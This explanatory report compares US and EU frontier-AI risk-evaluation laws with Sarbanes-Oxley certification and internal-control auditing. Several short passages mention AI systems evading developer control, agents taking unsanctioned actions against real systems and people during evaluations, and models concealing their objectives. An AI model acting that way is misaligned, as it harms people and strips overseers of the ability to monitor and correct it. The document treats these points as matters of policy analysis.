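# Statutory duties to evaluate and document AI risks: design and compliance

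## What a duty to evaluate and document risk is, and which laws contain one

A duty to evaluate and document is a legal obligation to assess specified risks and keep a written record of the assessment. A company that skips the assessment breaks the law even if its product never hurts anyone. Companies listed on US stock exchanges have had such a duty for their financial reporting since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to assess whether those models could do grave damage and to put the results in writing.

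The American laws concern damage on a very large scale. California's act, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. European law covers more kinds of harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists large-scale manipulation and violations of rights among those that the EU adds.

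### Care, disclosure and approval

A duty to evaluate and document risk differs from a duty of care, which obliges a company to take reasonable precautions. Courts usually apply a duty of care after someone gets hurt, when they ask whether the precautions were good enough. A company with excellent precautions can still breach a duty to evaluate by failing to assess or record its risks. California's legislature distinguished the two in the findings of SB 53, where it declared an intent to create more transparency and acknowledged that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care".

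A duty to disclose, by itself, covers only what the company already knows. A developer that never tests its model has nothing to report, which gives it some reason not to test. SB 53 contains both a duty to disclose and a duty to evaluate. Every frontier developer must publish a new model's release date, languages and intended uses, which it already knows. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, which requires it to carry out those assessments.

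An approval requirement goes further, because the government decides whether a product can be released. A drug company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Under SB 53, a developer may publish its report on the day it releases the model, and no official has to consent. CSIS recounts that the White House briefly considered approval for AI models, through a government review before release, in the spring of 2026, after the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. In June, officials settled for a voluntary scheme in which companies may give the government early access.

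The American statutes impose the duty to evaluate indirectly. SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which is the developer's own protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law prescribes no particular test. As Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, the company chooses the standards and methods, but the law holds it to them once it has written them down. The EU's AI Act directly requires the developer to evaluate the model.

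### Why legislators use it

A duty to evaluate and document risk suits cases where the company knows far more about the risks than the state does. A legislature that does not know which precautions are right can still require the company to investigate and keep a record that others can check.

California came to its approach after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Critics had attacked the bill for creating new liability for harm and for requiring developers to build in a means of shutting their models down. Newsom then commissioned a report from a group of academics. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, including safety practices, testing before release and effects after it. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state would rely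 on developers' expertise and let them design their own safety practices. Developers would publish what they do, and outsiders would be able to check it through independent evaluation, whistleblower protections and incident reports.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the legislator's problem as an evidence dilemma. Early rules may entrench measures that do not work, while late ones may leave the public exposed to serious harm, so a law that mainly produces evidence lets legislators act before they know which measures work. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank generally wary of regulation, similarly argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Legislators also had existing practice to build on, as the California legislature found that the major developers already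 published frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

These laws may not adequately verify what companies report. The California legislature removed a requirement for outside audits from an earlier version of SB 53, and New York's bill lost a similar requirement after fierce opposition. California's law now relies heavily on companies' own accounts, backed by a ban on materially false statements and protection for employees who speak up. CSIS observes that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while those that mirror industry practice became law. This probably reflects both a sensible consensus and industry influence on the drafting.

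### Enron, WorldCom and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Company law adopted a "trust but verify" approach long before AI law did, in response to fraud. Enron, a Texas energy trader, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after investors learned that it had kept debts off its books in partnerships, several of them run by its finance chief. WorldCom, a telephone company, filed in July 2002, a few weeks after admitting that it had booked $3.8 billion of operating costs as investments, which made losses look like profits.

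The WorldCom case illustrates the roles of the people on whom these duties fall. Officers are the executives who run a company from day to day. At WorldCom, the finance chief directed the false entries, and a jury convicted the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, who had testified that he knew nothing about them. Directors sit on the board, which appoints and supervises the officers. They work part-time and rely largely on what the officers choose to tell them. An internal auditor is an employee who checks the company's own books and procedures. Cynthia Cooper, who led internal audit at WorldCom, found the entries with her team and reported them to the board's audit committee. An external auditor is an independent firm that the company pays for an opinion on its accounts. Arthur Andersen audited both WorldCom and Enron, and also sold Enron consulting services. The regulator, in this case the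 Securities and Exchange Commission, could investigate and sue, but until something went wrong it saw little beyond what the companies filed.

In response, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which President George W. Bush signed on 30 July 2002. The chief executive and finance chief must certify the company's reports, which makes it harder for them to plead ignorance. Managers must assess the company's internal controls, meaning the procedures that prevent or catch errors, and at larger companies the external auditor must also give an opinion on them. The board's audit committee, rather than the company's officers, now hires and oversees that auditor. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms.

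People drafting AI laws look to this act because it lets the state police a business it does not fully understand, by making named people inside and outside the company responsible for the checks. The Illinois law borrows its vocabulary. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), an independent auditor with no financial stake in the developer must assess the developer's "internal controls" and sign the result. But accountants check figures against settled rules for what is correct, and AI has nothing comparable yet. Bommasani and colleagues write of "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation".

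### What a frontier model is, and what it means to test one

A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on a broad body of data and can be adapted to many different tasks. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. To train one, a developer runs large amounts of text, computer code and images through a network containing billions of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network predicts the data well, and further training enables it to answer questions or carry out tasks. Because developers don't program these abilities directly, they have to test a model to find out what it can do, which is the practical reason for a legal duty to evaluate.

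Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their day. "Most capable" is an awkward test for a statute, so the American laws instead set a threshold of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training. A machine doing a billion billion operations per second would take about three years to do that many.

Testing means giving the model tasks related to a particular danger and judging what it does. For weapons, a tester might ask questions that someone trying to make a weapon would need answered, and have specialists grade the replies. For hacking, the tester gives the model software tools and a closed network, then records how far it gets in. To test for loss of control, the tester can set a task that the model could finish faster by bypassing a restriction, and watch whether it does. The developer compares the results with a threshold it set beforehand. If the model crosses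 the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers, and then has people try to defeat them. The danger that remains is called the residual risk.

Success in such a test is strong evidence that a model has an ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one, since a more skilful tester might have drawn the ability out. Testing can also cause harm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 account from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, of nineteen events in ten evaluation runs where AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

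### The laws as they stand in December 2026

California was the first US state to require frontier AI developers to evaluate and document risk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The state attorney general enforces it, and the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally.

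Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025, but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the attorney general is the main enforcer, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write regulations and impose some smaller penalties itself.

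Illinois was the third state to act. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The paper also describes the act as the first of these laws to require an annual independent audit. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to keep a framework and undergo the audit begin in 2028. Only the attorney general can enforce it.

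The section on frontier developers in Connecticut's SB 5 contains no duty to evaluate a frontier model, although the state often appears on the same lists. Governor Ned Lamont signed the bill on 27 May 2026, as Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) reports. The section took effect on 1 October, and the attorney general enforces it. Its text, in Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) points out that the section does not require a safety framework either.

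The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates "general-purpose" AI models, its name for foundation models. It puts heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents. Under the act's timetable, these duties applied from 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, through its AI Office, could enforce them from a year later. Few other jurisdictions have followed. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own, which excludes the United States and China, and found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

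### Federal bills and the attempt to override state law

The United States has no federal statute of this kind. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026 with bipartisan support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting among the bill's requirements. Two other proposals are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the MONITOR Act as requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which the state laws do not require.

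Much of the fight in Washington has been over whether federal law should displace, or preempt, the state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation and dropped it. President Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 then set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration finds onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state law. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, produced a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that the override covered laws on AI development.

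None of this has repealed a state law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus that month and a president still opposed to regulation. By early December, opinion had shifted towards the states. Transformer reports that none of the three main federal proposals, including a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, would override stronger state laws. Federal law prevails over state law under the Constitution, but an executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute. The privacy group EPIC, which has contested each federal move since December 2025, argues that no president or agency can erase the state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's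 late-November report, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of the state's own incident reports, and New York has a similar provision. Illinois would accept federal compliance in place of its whole act. However, the version that the state Senate passed, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, allows this only if the federal rule requires an independent audit at least as strict in substance as the state's.

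## How officers certify reports and controls

A certification is a signed statement by a named officer that a report is accurate or that the company has met a duty. Sarbanes-Oxley requires two certifications each from the chief executive and the chief financial officer of every company that files annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Section 302 requires a detailed certification about the report and the controls behind it. Section 906 requires a short one, and signing it falsely can be punished by prison.

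### What officers state under section 302

Section 302, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, has six items. Each officer certifies that:

1. the officer has reviewed the report;
2. "based on the officer's knowledge", the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and leaves out no material fact whose absence would make it misleading;
3. again on the officer's knowledge, the financial statements and other financial information "fairly present in all material respects" the company's condition and results;
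4. the signing officers are responsible for internal controls, have designed them so that material information reaches the officers, have evaluated whether they work, and have put their conclusions in the report;
5. the officers have told the external auditor and the board's audit committee about all significant deficiencies in the controls, any material weaknesses, and "any fraud, whether or not material" by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls;
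6. the report indicates whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation, including any repairs.

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. A material weakness is a control failure serious enough that a material misstatement could reasonably go undetected. A significant deficiency is less serious but should still be reported to the audit committee.

Officers certify a report's accuracy based only on what they know, so an officer deceived by subordinates can sign that statement honestly. The statements about controls have no such qualification, because they concern what the officers themselves did. A chief executive who certifies an evaluation that never took place has signed a false statement, even if every figure in the accounts is right. An officer who pleads ignorance today, as Bernard Ebbers did over WorldCom, must also explain why they signed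 a statement that the controls would bring such matters to their attention.

According to the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), which put the section into effect, a fair presentation requires a company to choose suitable accounting policies and add whatever investors need for an accurate picture, in addition to following accounting rules. The SEC also introduced the term "disclosure controls" for the procedures that gather everything a company must report, including non-financial facts such as new risks to the business. It uses "internal controls" for controls over the accounts. The statute requires an evaluation within 90 days before the report, but the current rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure controls and procedures* (2003), requires the officers' conclusions as of the end of the period the report covers.

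Officers may not change a word of the prescribed text. In Freedom Holding Corp.'s *Certification of Principal Financial Officer*, the finance chief gives his name and certifies, "I have reviewed this quarterly report". The SEC acknowledged that officers were already liable before 2002 for misstatements in reports they signed. The new liability came mainly from the statements about controls. In 2016 a federal appeals court held in *SEC v. Jensen* that a false certificate is itself a violation for which the SEC can sue the officer. Under section 304, the chief executive and finance chief must repay a year's bonuses and profits from selling company shares if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts. The same court held that this applies even if the misconduct was not their own.

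### The criminal certificate

Section 906, part of the criminal code in *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, requires the two officers to certify that the report "fully complies" with the securities law's reporting requirements and fairly presents the company's finances. It does not require them to certify anything about controls. An officer who signs "knowing" that the report falls short faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison. If the officer "willfully certifies" it with the same knowledge, the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years.

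Congress defined neither "knowing" nor "willfully". In criminal law "willfully" usually means that the defendant knew the act was unlawful, and few chief executives could probably sign a certificate they knew was false without realising that. An exception might be an officer whom a lawyer had wrongly advised that the law allowed the omission. Carelessness satisfies neither test, though courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge. Although the section's title refers to a "failure" to certify, its penalties apply only to people who do certify.

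Companies at first delivered these certificates in various ways, including private letters to the SEC. After talks with the Justice Department, the SEC required companies to file both certificates as exhibits to the report so that investors and prosecutors could check them (SEC, *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, 2003).

### What stands behind a signature

The chief executive of a company with fifty subsidiaries cannot personally check its ledgers. The SEC let companies design their own process and estimated that certification would add about five hours of work per report, for "reading and thinking critically". It recommended one mechanism, a disclosure committee that decides what is material and reports to the senior officers.

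In practice, the heads of divisions and subsidiaries sign sub-certificates before each filing. These are internal statements that their figures are right and that they have reported any fraud or control failure they know of. Anyone who can't sign without reservation writes down the exception. The disclosure committee, which typically includes the chief accountant, the general counsel and the head of internal audit, reviews the exceptions, questions the people responsible and decides whether the report must change. The two certifying officers sign only after the committee's minutes and the signed sub-certificates have been put on file.

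The law does not require sub-certificates, and they don't transfer the officers' responsibility to anyone else. They make it harder for managers to keep quiet about a problem, because doing so would mean signing a false statement. They also protect the officers, who can produce their subordinates' signed assurances if the accounts turn out to be false, though a signature doesn't prove that anyone checked.

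Companies' use of AI is making it harder for officers to certify reports. Sampath (2026) describes officers who certify figures that a model proposed and no employee can explain. Orr (2026), in *Sarbanes Oxley and the AI governance gap*, argues that relying on unvalidated AI tools may raise the standard for the "reasonable basis" an officer needs. Orr, who works for an insurance broker, knew of no securities lawsuit on this issue as of March 2026.

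### Richard Scrushy and the limits of prosecution

Richard Scrushy, the founder and chief executive of the Alabama hospital chain HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried for false certification under the Act. HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, including all five former finance chiefs, who testified against Scrushy. One of the five, Weston Smith, had pleaded guilty to false certification among other charges. The judge rejected an argument that section 906 was too vague to enforce. In June 2005 the jury acquitted Scrushy on all 36 counts.

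The defence had argued that subordinates ran the fraud, hid it from Scrushy and then lied to shorten their own sentences. Prosecutors had covert recordings but relied heavily on those subordinates' testimony. The certificate proved that Scrushy had vouched for the accounts, but prosecutors still had to prove that he knew they were false, as they would have had to before 2002. In 2009 an Alabama judge, deciding a shareholders' civil suit on a lower standard of proof, found Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

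Prosecutors have rarely charged anyone under section 906 since then. If they can prove that an executive knew the accounts were false, they can usually prove securities fraud, which carries up to 25 years in prison under the U.S. Code and also applies to people who did not sign a certification. The threat of prison may still make officers ask more questions before they sign, which a count of prosecutions would not show.

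### Whether certification changed reporting

The cleanest evidence on certification alone comes from an SEC order of June 2002, a month before the Act, which required the heads of 947 large companies to certify their recent reports under oath. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found no measurable stock market reaction. Hirtle (2006) studied the 42 bank holding companies under the order and found that their shares rose by 0.3 to 0.6 per cent more than expected around certification, with larger gains for banks whose business was harder for outsiders to judge. Investors may therefore value certification more when they have less information about a company. But share prices reflect what investors believe, and neither study tested whether the reports became more accurate.

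Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but did more real earnings management, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts at the end of a quarter to lift reported profit. Managers seem to have switched from a practice that the new duties exposed to one that is usually legal. The Act changed auditing, board committees and penalties at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the shift came from certification.

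### New York's cybersecurity certificate

New York's Department of Financial Services has required a certificate about risk management, rather than accounts, since its cybersecurity rule for banks, insurers and other licensed firms took effect in 2017. Under section 500.17, as amended in 2023, each firm must file one of two documents by 15 April every year. It can certify that it materially complied with the rule in the previous year, based on data and documents sufficient to demonstrate this. Otherwise it must acknowledge that it did not comply, identify each section it failed to meet, describe the failure, and either give a timetable for fixing it or confirm that it has been fixed. The firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer both sign, and the firm keeps the supporting records for five years.

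This design has two advantages over section 302. It pairs the executive who controls the budget with the one who knows the systems. It also lets a firm with defects file an honest document, which removes an excuse for signing a false one.

The department has penalised firms over false certificates. In April 2021 the broker National Securities Corporation agreed to pay $3 million because it had certified compliance for 2019 without fully installing the second login step, called multi-factor authentication, that the rule required. The next month the insurers First Unum and Paul Revere agreed to pay $1.8 million over similar failings. Both penalties also covered the underlying security lapses, and the companies paid them, not the executives who signed. These cases were far easier to prove than Scrushy's because an investigator can check whether a firm had installed a login control without having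 to establish what anyone knew.

### No personal certificate in the frontier AI laws

None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union appears to require a named officer to certify a developer's risk assessment. New York put its AI office in the department that runs the cybersecurity rule, but *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) describes duties that fall on the developer as a company. The developer must publish a framework, send the state confidential summaries of its risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act does require a signed declaration of conformity for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The declaration gives the signer's name and position, but that person signs for the company,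 and the requirement does not cover general-purpose models as such.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The signer would have had to assess how much harm the model could cause and the risk that the developer's safety protocol would fail to prevent it, and describe how they had verified compliance. An earlier draft required these statements to be made under penalty of perjury, but the legislature replaced that with civil penalties after developers objected.

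### What section 302 reaches at a listed AI developer

Alphabet and Meta, which both train frontier models, have filed section 302 certificates for many years. Anthropic came under the same requirement when it went public on 19 November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) needed no certificate because section 302 covers only periodic reports. Its first certificates should come with its 2026 annual report, early in 2027.

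Those certificates will cover what Anthropic tells investors about the dangers of its models. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that insurers might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. If similar warnings go into the annual report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its finance chief will have to certify that, to their knowledge, the warnings are not misleading.

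The statements on disclosure controls also cover how information reaches the people who sign. If a safety team finds that a model can evade the company's monitoring, and the finding is serious enough to matter to investors, the company needs a procedure for reporting it to them. In 2021 the title insurer First American paid the SEC about $490,000 because it lacked such a procedure. Its security staff had known for months about a flaw that exposed customers' documents, but the executives who issued the company's public statements had not heard that the staff knew.

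State AI laws will give officers more information about risks. Connecticut requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of employees' anonymous reports about catastrophic risk. Pao and colleagues expect shareholders to cite these summaries as evidence that a company knew its public account of a risk was false. They cite a suit against General Motors and its driverless-car unit, Cruise. The judge in that case compared public statements about an accident with what the companies had to tell regulators, and let key claims proceed. An officer who receives such a summary will also find it harder to certify a report "based on my knowledge" and later claim not to have known about the risks in the summary.

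Even so, section 302 misses most of what an AI safety law is for:

- It protects investors. A danger to the public counts only so far as it matters to someone deciding whether to buy or hold the shares.
- It follows the financial calendar. A developer can release a model in the middle of a quarter, and neither the published safety report nor a Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events between reports, needs a certificate.
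- Its controls concern reporting. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed the SEC's claim that weak cybersecurity at the software company SolarWinds was a failure of internal accounting controls, and weak safeguards on a model would probably fare no better.
- It does not apply to a developer that files no periodic reports with the SEC.

Warnings about risk are also harder to check than figures. Nolan called Anthropic's risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever seen from a company going public, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" in the same document.

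### Proposals for an AI certificate

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) proposes applying the Act's main parts to AI developers, including personal certification, independent audits, internal controls and an oversight body. It objects that developers now report on their own safety tests "without independent verification or personal liability for misrepresentation". Under a milder proposal from Anthropic, a developer would certify that it has complied with its own framework and separately confirm, before releasing a frontier model, that it has put the framework into practice. The company would issue this certificate, and putting one person's name on it would be a further step.

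The main objection is that nobody can vouch for a model's safety the way a finance chief vouches for accounts. A developer has no ledger to check against, only test results, which may be getting less reliable. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may reduce its ability to measure their alignment. It also told them that the models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research". An officer there would therefore be certifying the models partly on the basis of the models' own work.

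The objection is strong against a certificate of outcome, which might read:

> I certify that this model, with its safeguards in place, does not present a catastrophic risk.

A careful officer could not certify a safety outcome without many qualifications, and a reckless one could certify it and later say that the science had been uncertain. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how much judgement an outcome test involves. It treats the mitigation of risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and it has licensed outside organisations assess this at the largest developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a wider set of proposals in which such organisations would compete to certify developers against safety outcomes that the state chooses. They would still need a way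 to measure those outcomes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI plan for specifying the override of state law in far more detail than its measurement methods and thresholds.

The usual reply is to certify the process instead:

> I certify that the company carried out every assessment that its published framework requires for this model, except those listed here with reasons. I have read the results, including any that crossed a risk threshold. I have given the board and the auditor every significant unresolved safety objection from staff. Based on my knowledge, the published summary fairly presents what the assessments found.

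An officer can know whether these statements are true, and an investigator can check most of them against the company's files. The wording borrows from section 302, which has officers certify the report's description of the company and the work that produced it. It does not ask them to promise that the company will stay solvent. Like New York's acknowledgement of non-compliance, the list of exceptions gives an officer who finds a gap something truthful to sign.

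However, a developer that writes an undemanding framework can comply with it fully, certify that it did, and still release a dangerous model. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* therefore argues that self-certification is not enough and that release should depend on independent audits against a defined standard. This is a good argument against relying on certification alone, but a weaker one against requiring it at all, because auditors depend on the developer for access and records, and a named officer who has certified that the records are complete has a personal reason to make sure they are.

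If legislators add a certificate to the frontier laws, the process version is the better choice. The chief executive and whoever runs the safety evaluations should both sign it, following New York's two-signature rule. Legislators should require it at each major release as well as annually, because a model can change hands or spread within days of its release, long before an annual statement is due.

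## How managers test controls and auditors attest to them

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires officers to state that they have evaluated the company's controls. Section 404, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Management assessment of internal controls*, adds a formal annual report on them. Under subsection (a), every annual report must contain the managers' assessment of whether the controls over financial reporting were effective at the end of the financial year. Under subsection (b), the firm that audits the accounts must "attest to, and report on" that assessment. Subsection (c) exempts smaller companies from the attestation but not from the assessment. Section 404 takes up less than a page, and the SEC and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) set out the method in far longer rules and standards.

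The duty covers only financial reporting. When the SEC wrote its rule in 2003, a few commenters wanted it to cover the management of business risk in general. The SEC declined, partly because of the cost and partly because independent accountants had not traditionally tested controls outside financial reporting.

### Choosing a framework and finding the risks

Managers cannot judge whether controls are effective until they know what "effective" means. The SEC's first draft borrowed a definition from an auditing standard, and several commenters objected that it gave managers no measure to judge by. The final rule requires a recognised framework. Nearly all US companies use the one that COSO, a joint body of five American accounting associations, first published in 1992. It has five components:

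- the control environment, which includes the integrity of senior managers and the board's oversight of them;
- risk assessment, in which the company works out what could go wrong;
- control activities, such as approvals and reconciliations;
- information and communication, so that staff receive what they need to do their part;
- monitoring, which shows whether the other components still work.

Controls are effective under COSO only if all five components are present and working. The SEC (2007) acknowledged in its guidance to managers that judging this is subjective.

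Under the guidance, managers start from the accounts and consider how each figure could be wrong. They then identify the controls that would prevent or catch a material error, and keep evidence to support their choice. They can leave out controls that duplicate others. For example, if one review at the end of the period would reliably catch a material error in interest costs, managers may not need to examine any other control over interest.

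### One control, followed through the year

Suppose a telephone company builds some lines and rents capacity on others. It records the cost of building a line as an asset and charges it against profit over many years, while rent reduces profit at once. WorldCom made false entries that moved rental costs into assets, so this company's managers list such entries as a risk. Their control covers any entry of more than $1 million that moves a cost into assets. Before anyone posts the entry, an accountant who did not prepare it must match it to an approved construction project and sign it.

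The managers first test the design by asking whether the control would work if everyone followed it. In what auditors call a walkthrough, they trace one entry from the original invoice to the published accounts and question the people who handle it. If staff could split a large entry into several of $900,000, the design would be faulty.

They then test whether the control operated as designed. The company's internal auditors pick 25 of the year's 300 entries and look for the signature and the project file. In three cases the same person prepared and approved the entry. The usual reviewer had been on leave for two months, and nobody had taken over.

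The managers now have to grade the failure. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard that auditors follow in these audits, has three grades:

| Grade | Definition | Whom the auditor must tell |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The design or operation of a control does not let staff prevent or detect misstatements in time | Managers |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee financial reporting | Managers and the audit committee |
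| Material weakness | There is a reasonable possibility that the controls will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time | Managers, the audit committee and the public |

The grade depends on what could have gone wrong, so the telephone company's failure still matters even though all three entries turn out to be correct. Entries worth $80 million went through during the two months, and a misstatement of $20 million would be material. If nothing else would have caught an error of that size, the company has a material weakness. If another team compares construction spending with the budget every month, closely enough to notice a $20 million discrepancy, that compensating control may reduce the failure to a significant deficiency. Several small failures that affect the same account can also add up to a material weakness.

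Managers report on the controls as they stand on the last day of the financial year, and they can't report that the controls are effective if even one material weakness remains on that day. If the company fixes a weak control by appointing a second reviewer in September, and the control then works until the year ends in December, its managers can report that the controls are effective, although they should consider disclosing the earlier weakness.

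### The auditor's own opinion

The auditor applies the same framework as the managers but chooses its own tests. *AS 2201* ranks four kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. Asking staff is never enough by itself to show that a control works. At the telephone company, an auditor could take a fresh sample of entries and match each one to its project file. The auditor may also use the internal auditors' work if they are competent and objective, but it should do more of the testing itself where the risk is higher. It should also vary its tests from year to year so that staff cannot predict them.

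The auditor must test controls directly, because error-free accounts do not prove that the controls work. Strong signs of a material weakness include fraud of any size by senior managers and a material error that the auditor found but the company's controls would have missed.

If a material weakness exists at the end of the year, the auditor must give an adverse opinion on the controls, even if the managers have disclosed it. The accounts can still receive a clean opinion, because the auditor also checks the figures directly. If the company restricts the auditor's work, the auditor must decline to give an opinion or withdraw.

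The auditor's opinion gives reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. *AS 2201* acknowledges that employees can collude to defeat controls and that senior managers can override them. The auditor isn't required to look for anything less severe than a material weakness, so a clean opinion does not mean the auditor found no faults.

### Japan's version

Japan adopted a similar duty in its Financial Instruments and Exchange Act of 2006, which applied to financial years starting from April 2008. Managers assess the controls and publish a report, as they do in the United States. The Japanese auditor then gives an opinion on whether that report is fair, but no separate opinion on the controls themselves.

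If the managers of a Japanese company correctly report a material weakness, their auditor can give a clean opinion because the report is accurate. An American auditor would have to give an adverse opinion on the controls. American auditors originally gave opinions on both the managers' assessment and the controls. In 2007, the SEC and the PCAOB replaced these with a single opinion on the controls (Jones Day, *SEC Adopts Section 404 Interpretive Guidance and Rule Amendments*).

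Japan designed its system to cost less after watching American companies struggle with theirs. Its original guidance let managers concentrate on the business units that together produced about two-thirds of sales, and within those mainly on sales, money owed by customers and inventory. Regulators revised the guidance in 2023 because some companies were applying these measures mechanically and missing risks elsewhere. Managers who honestly report a weakness still get a clean opinion from the auditor, which gives them a reason to be candid. But this means a clean opinion does not show that the controls work, so readers also have to look at what the managers reported.

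### Who checks the auditors

Auditors have a reason to be lenient because the companies they audit pay them, and consulting fees like those Enron paid Arthur Andersen strengthen that reason. Sarbanes-Oxley therefore bars auditors from selling bookkeeping, financial system design and most other consulting services to the companies they audit. The lead partner on an audit must hand over to another partner after five years. An audit firm also cannot audit a company if its chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit at that firm within the past year.

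The PCAOB is a private non-profit body under the SEC's supervision. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the PCAOB registers audit firms, inspects them, sets auditing standards, and investigates and punishes violations. Inspectors visit the largest firms every year and others at least every three years. They select audits, read the working papers and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. They found serious gaps in 46 per cent of the audits they examined in 2023 and in 39 per cent in 2024. These figures probably overstate the problem, because inspectors choose many audits for their higher risk, but they show that trained auditors with detailed standards still often fall short.

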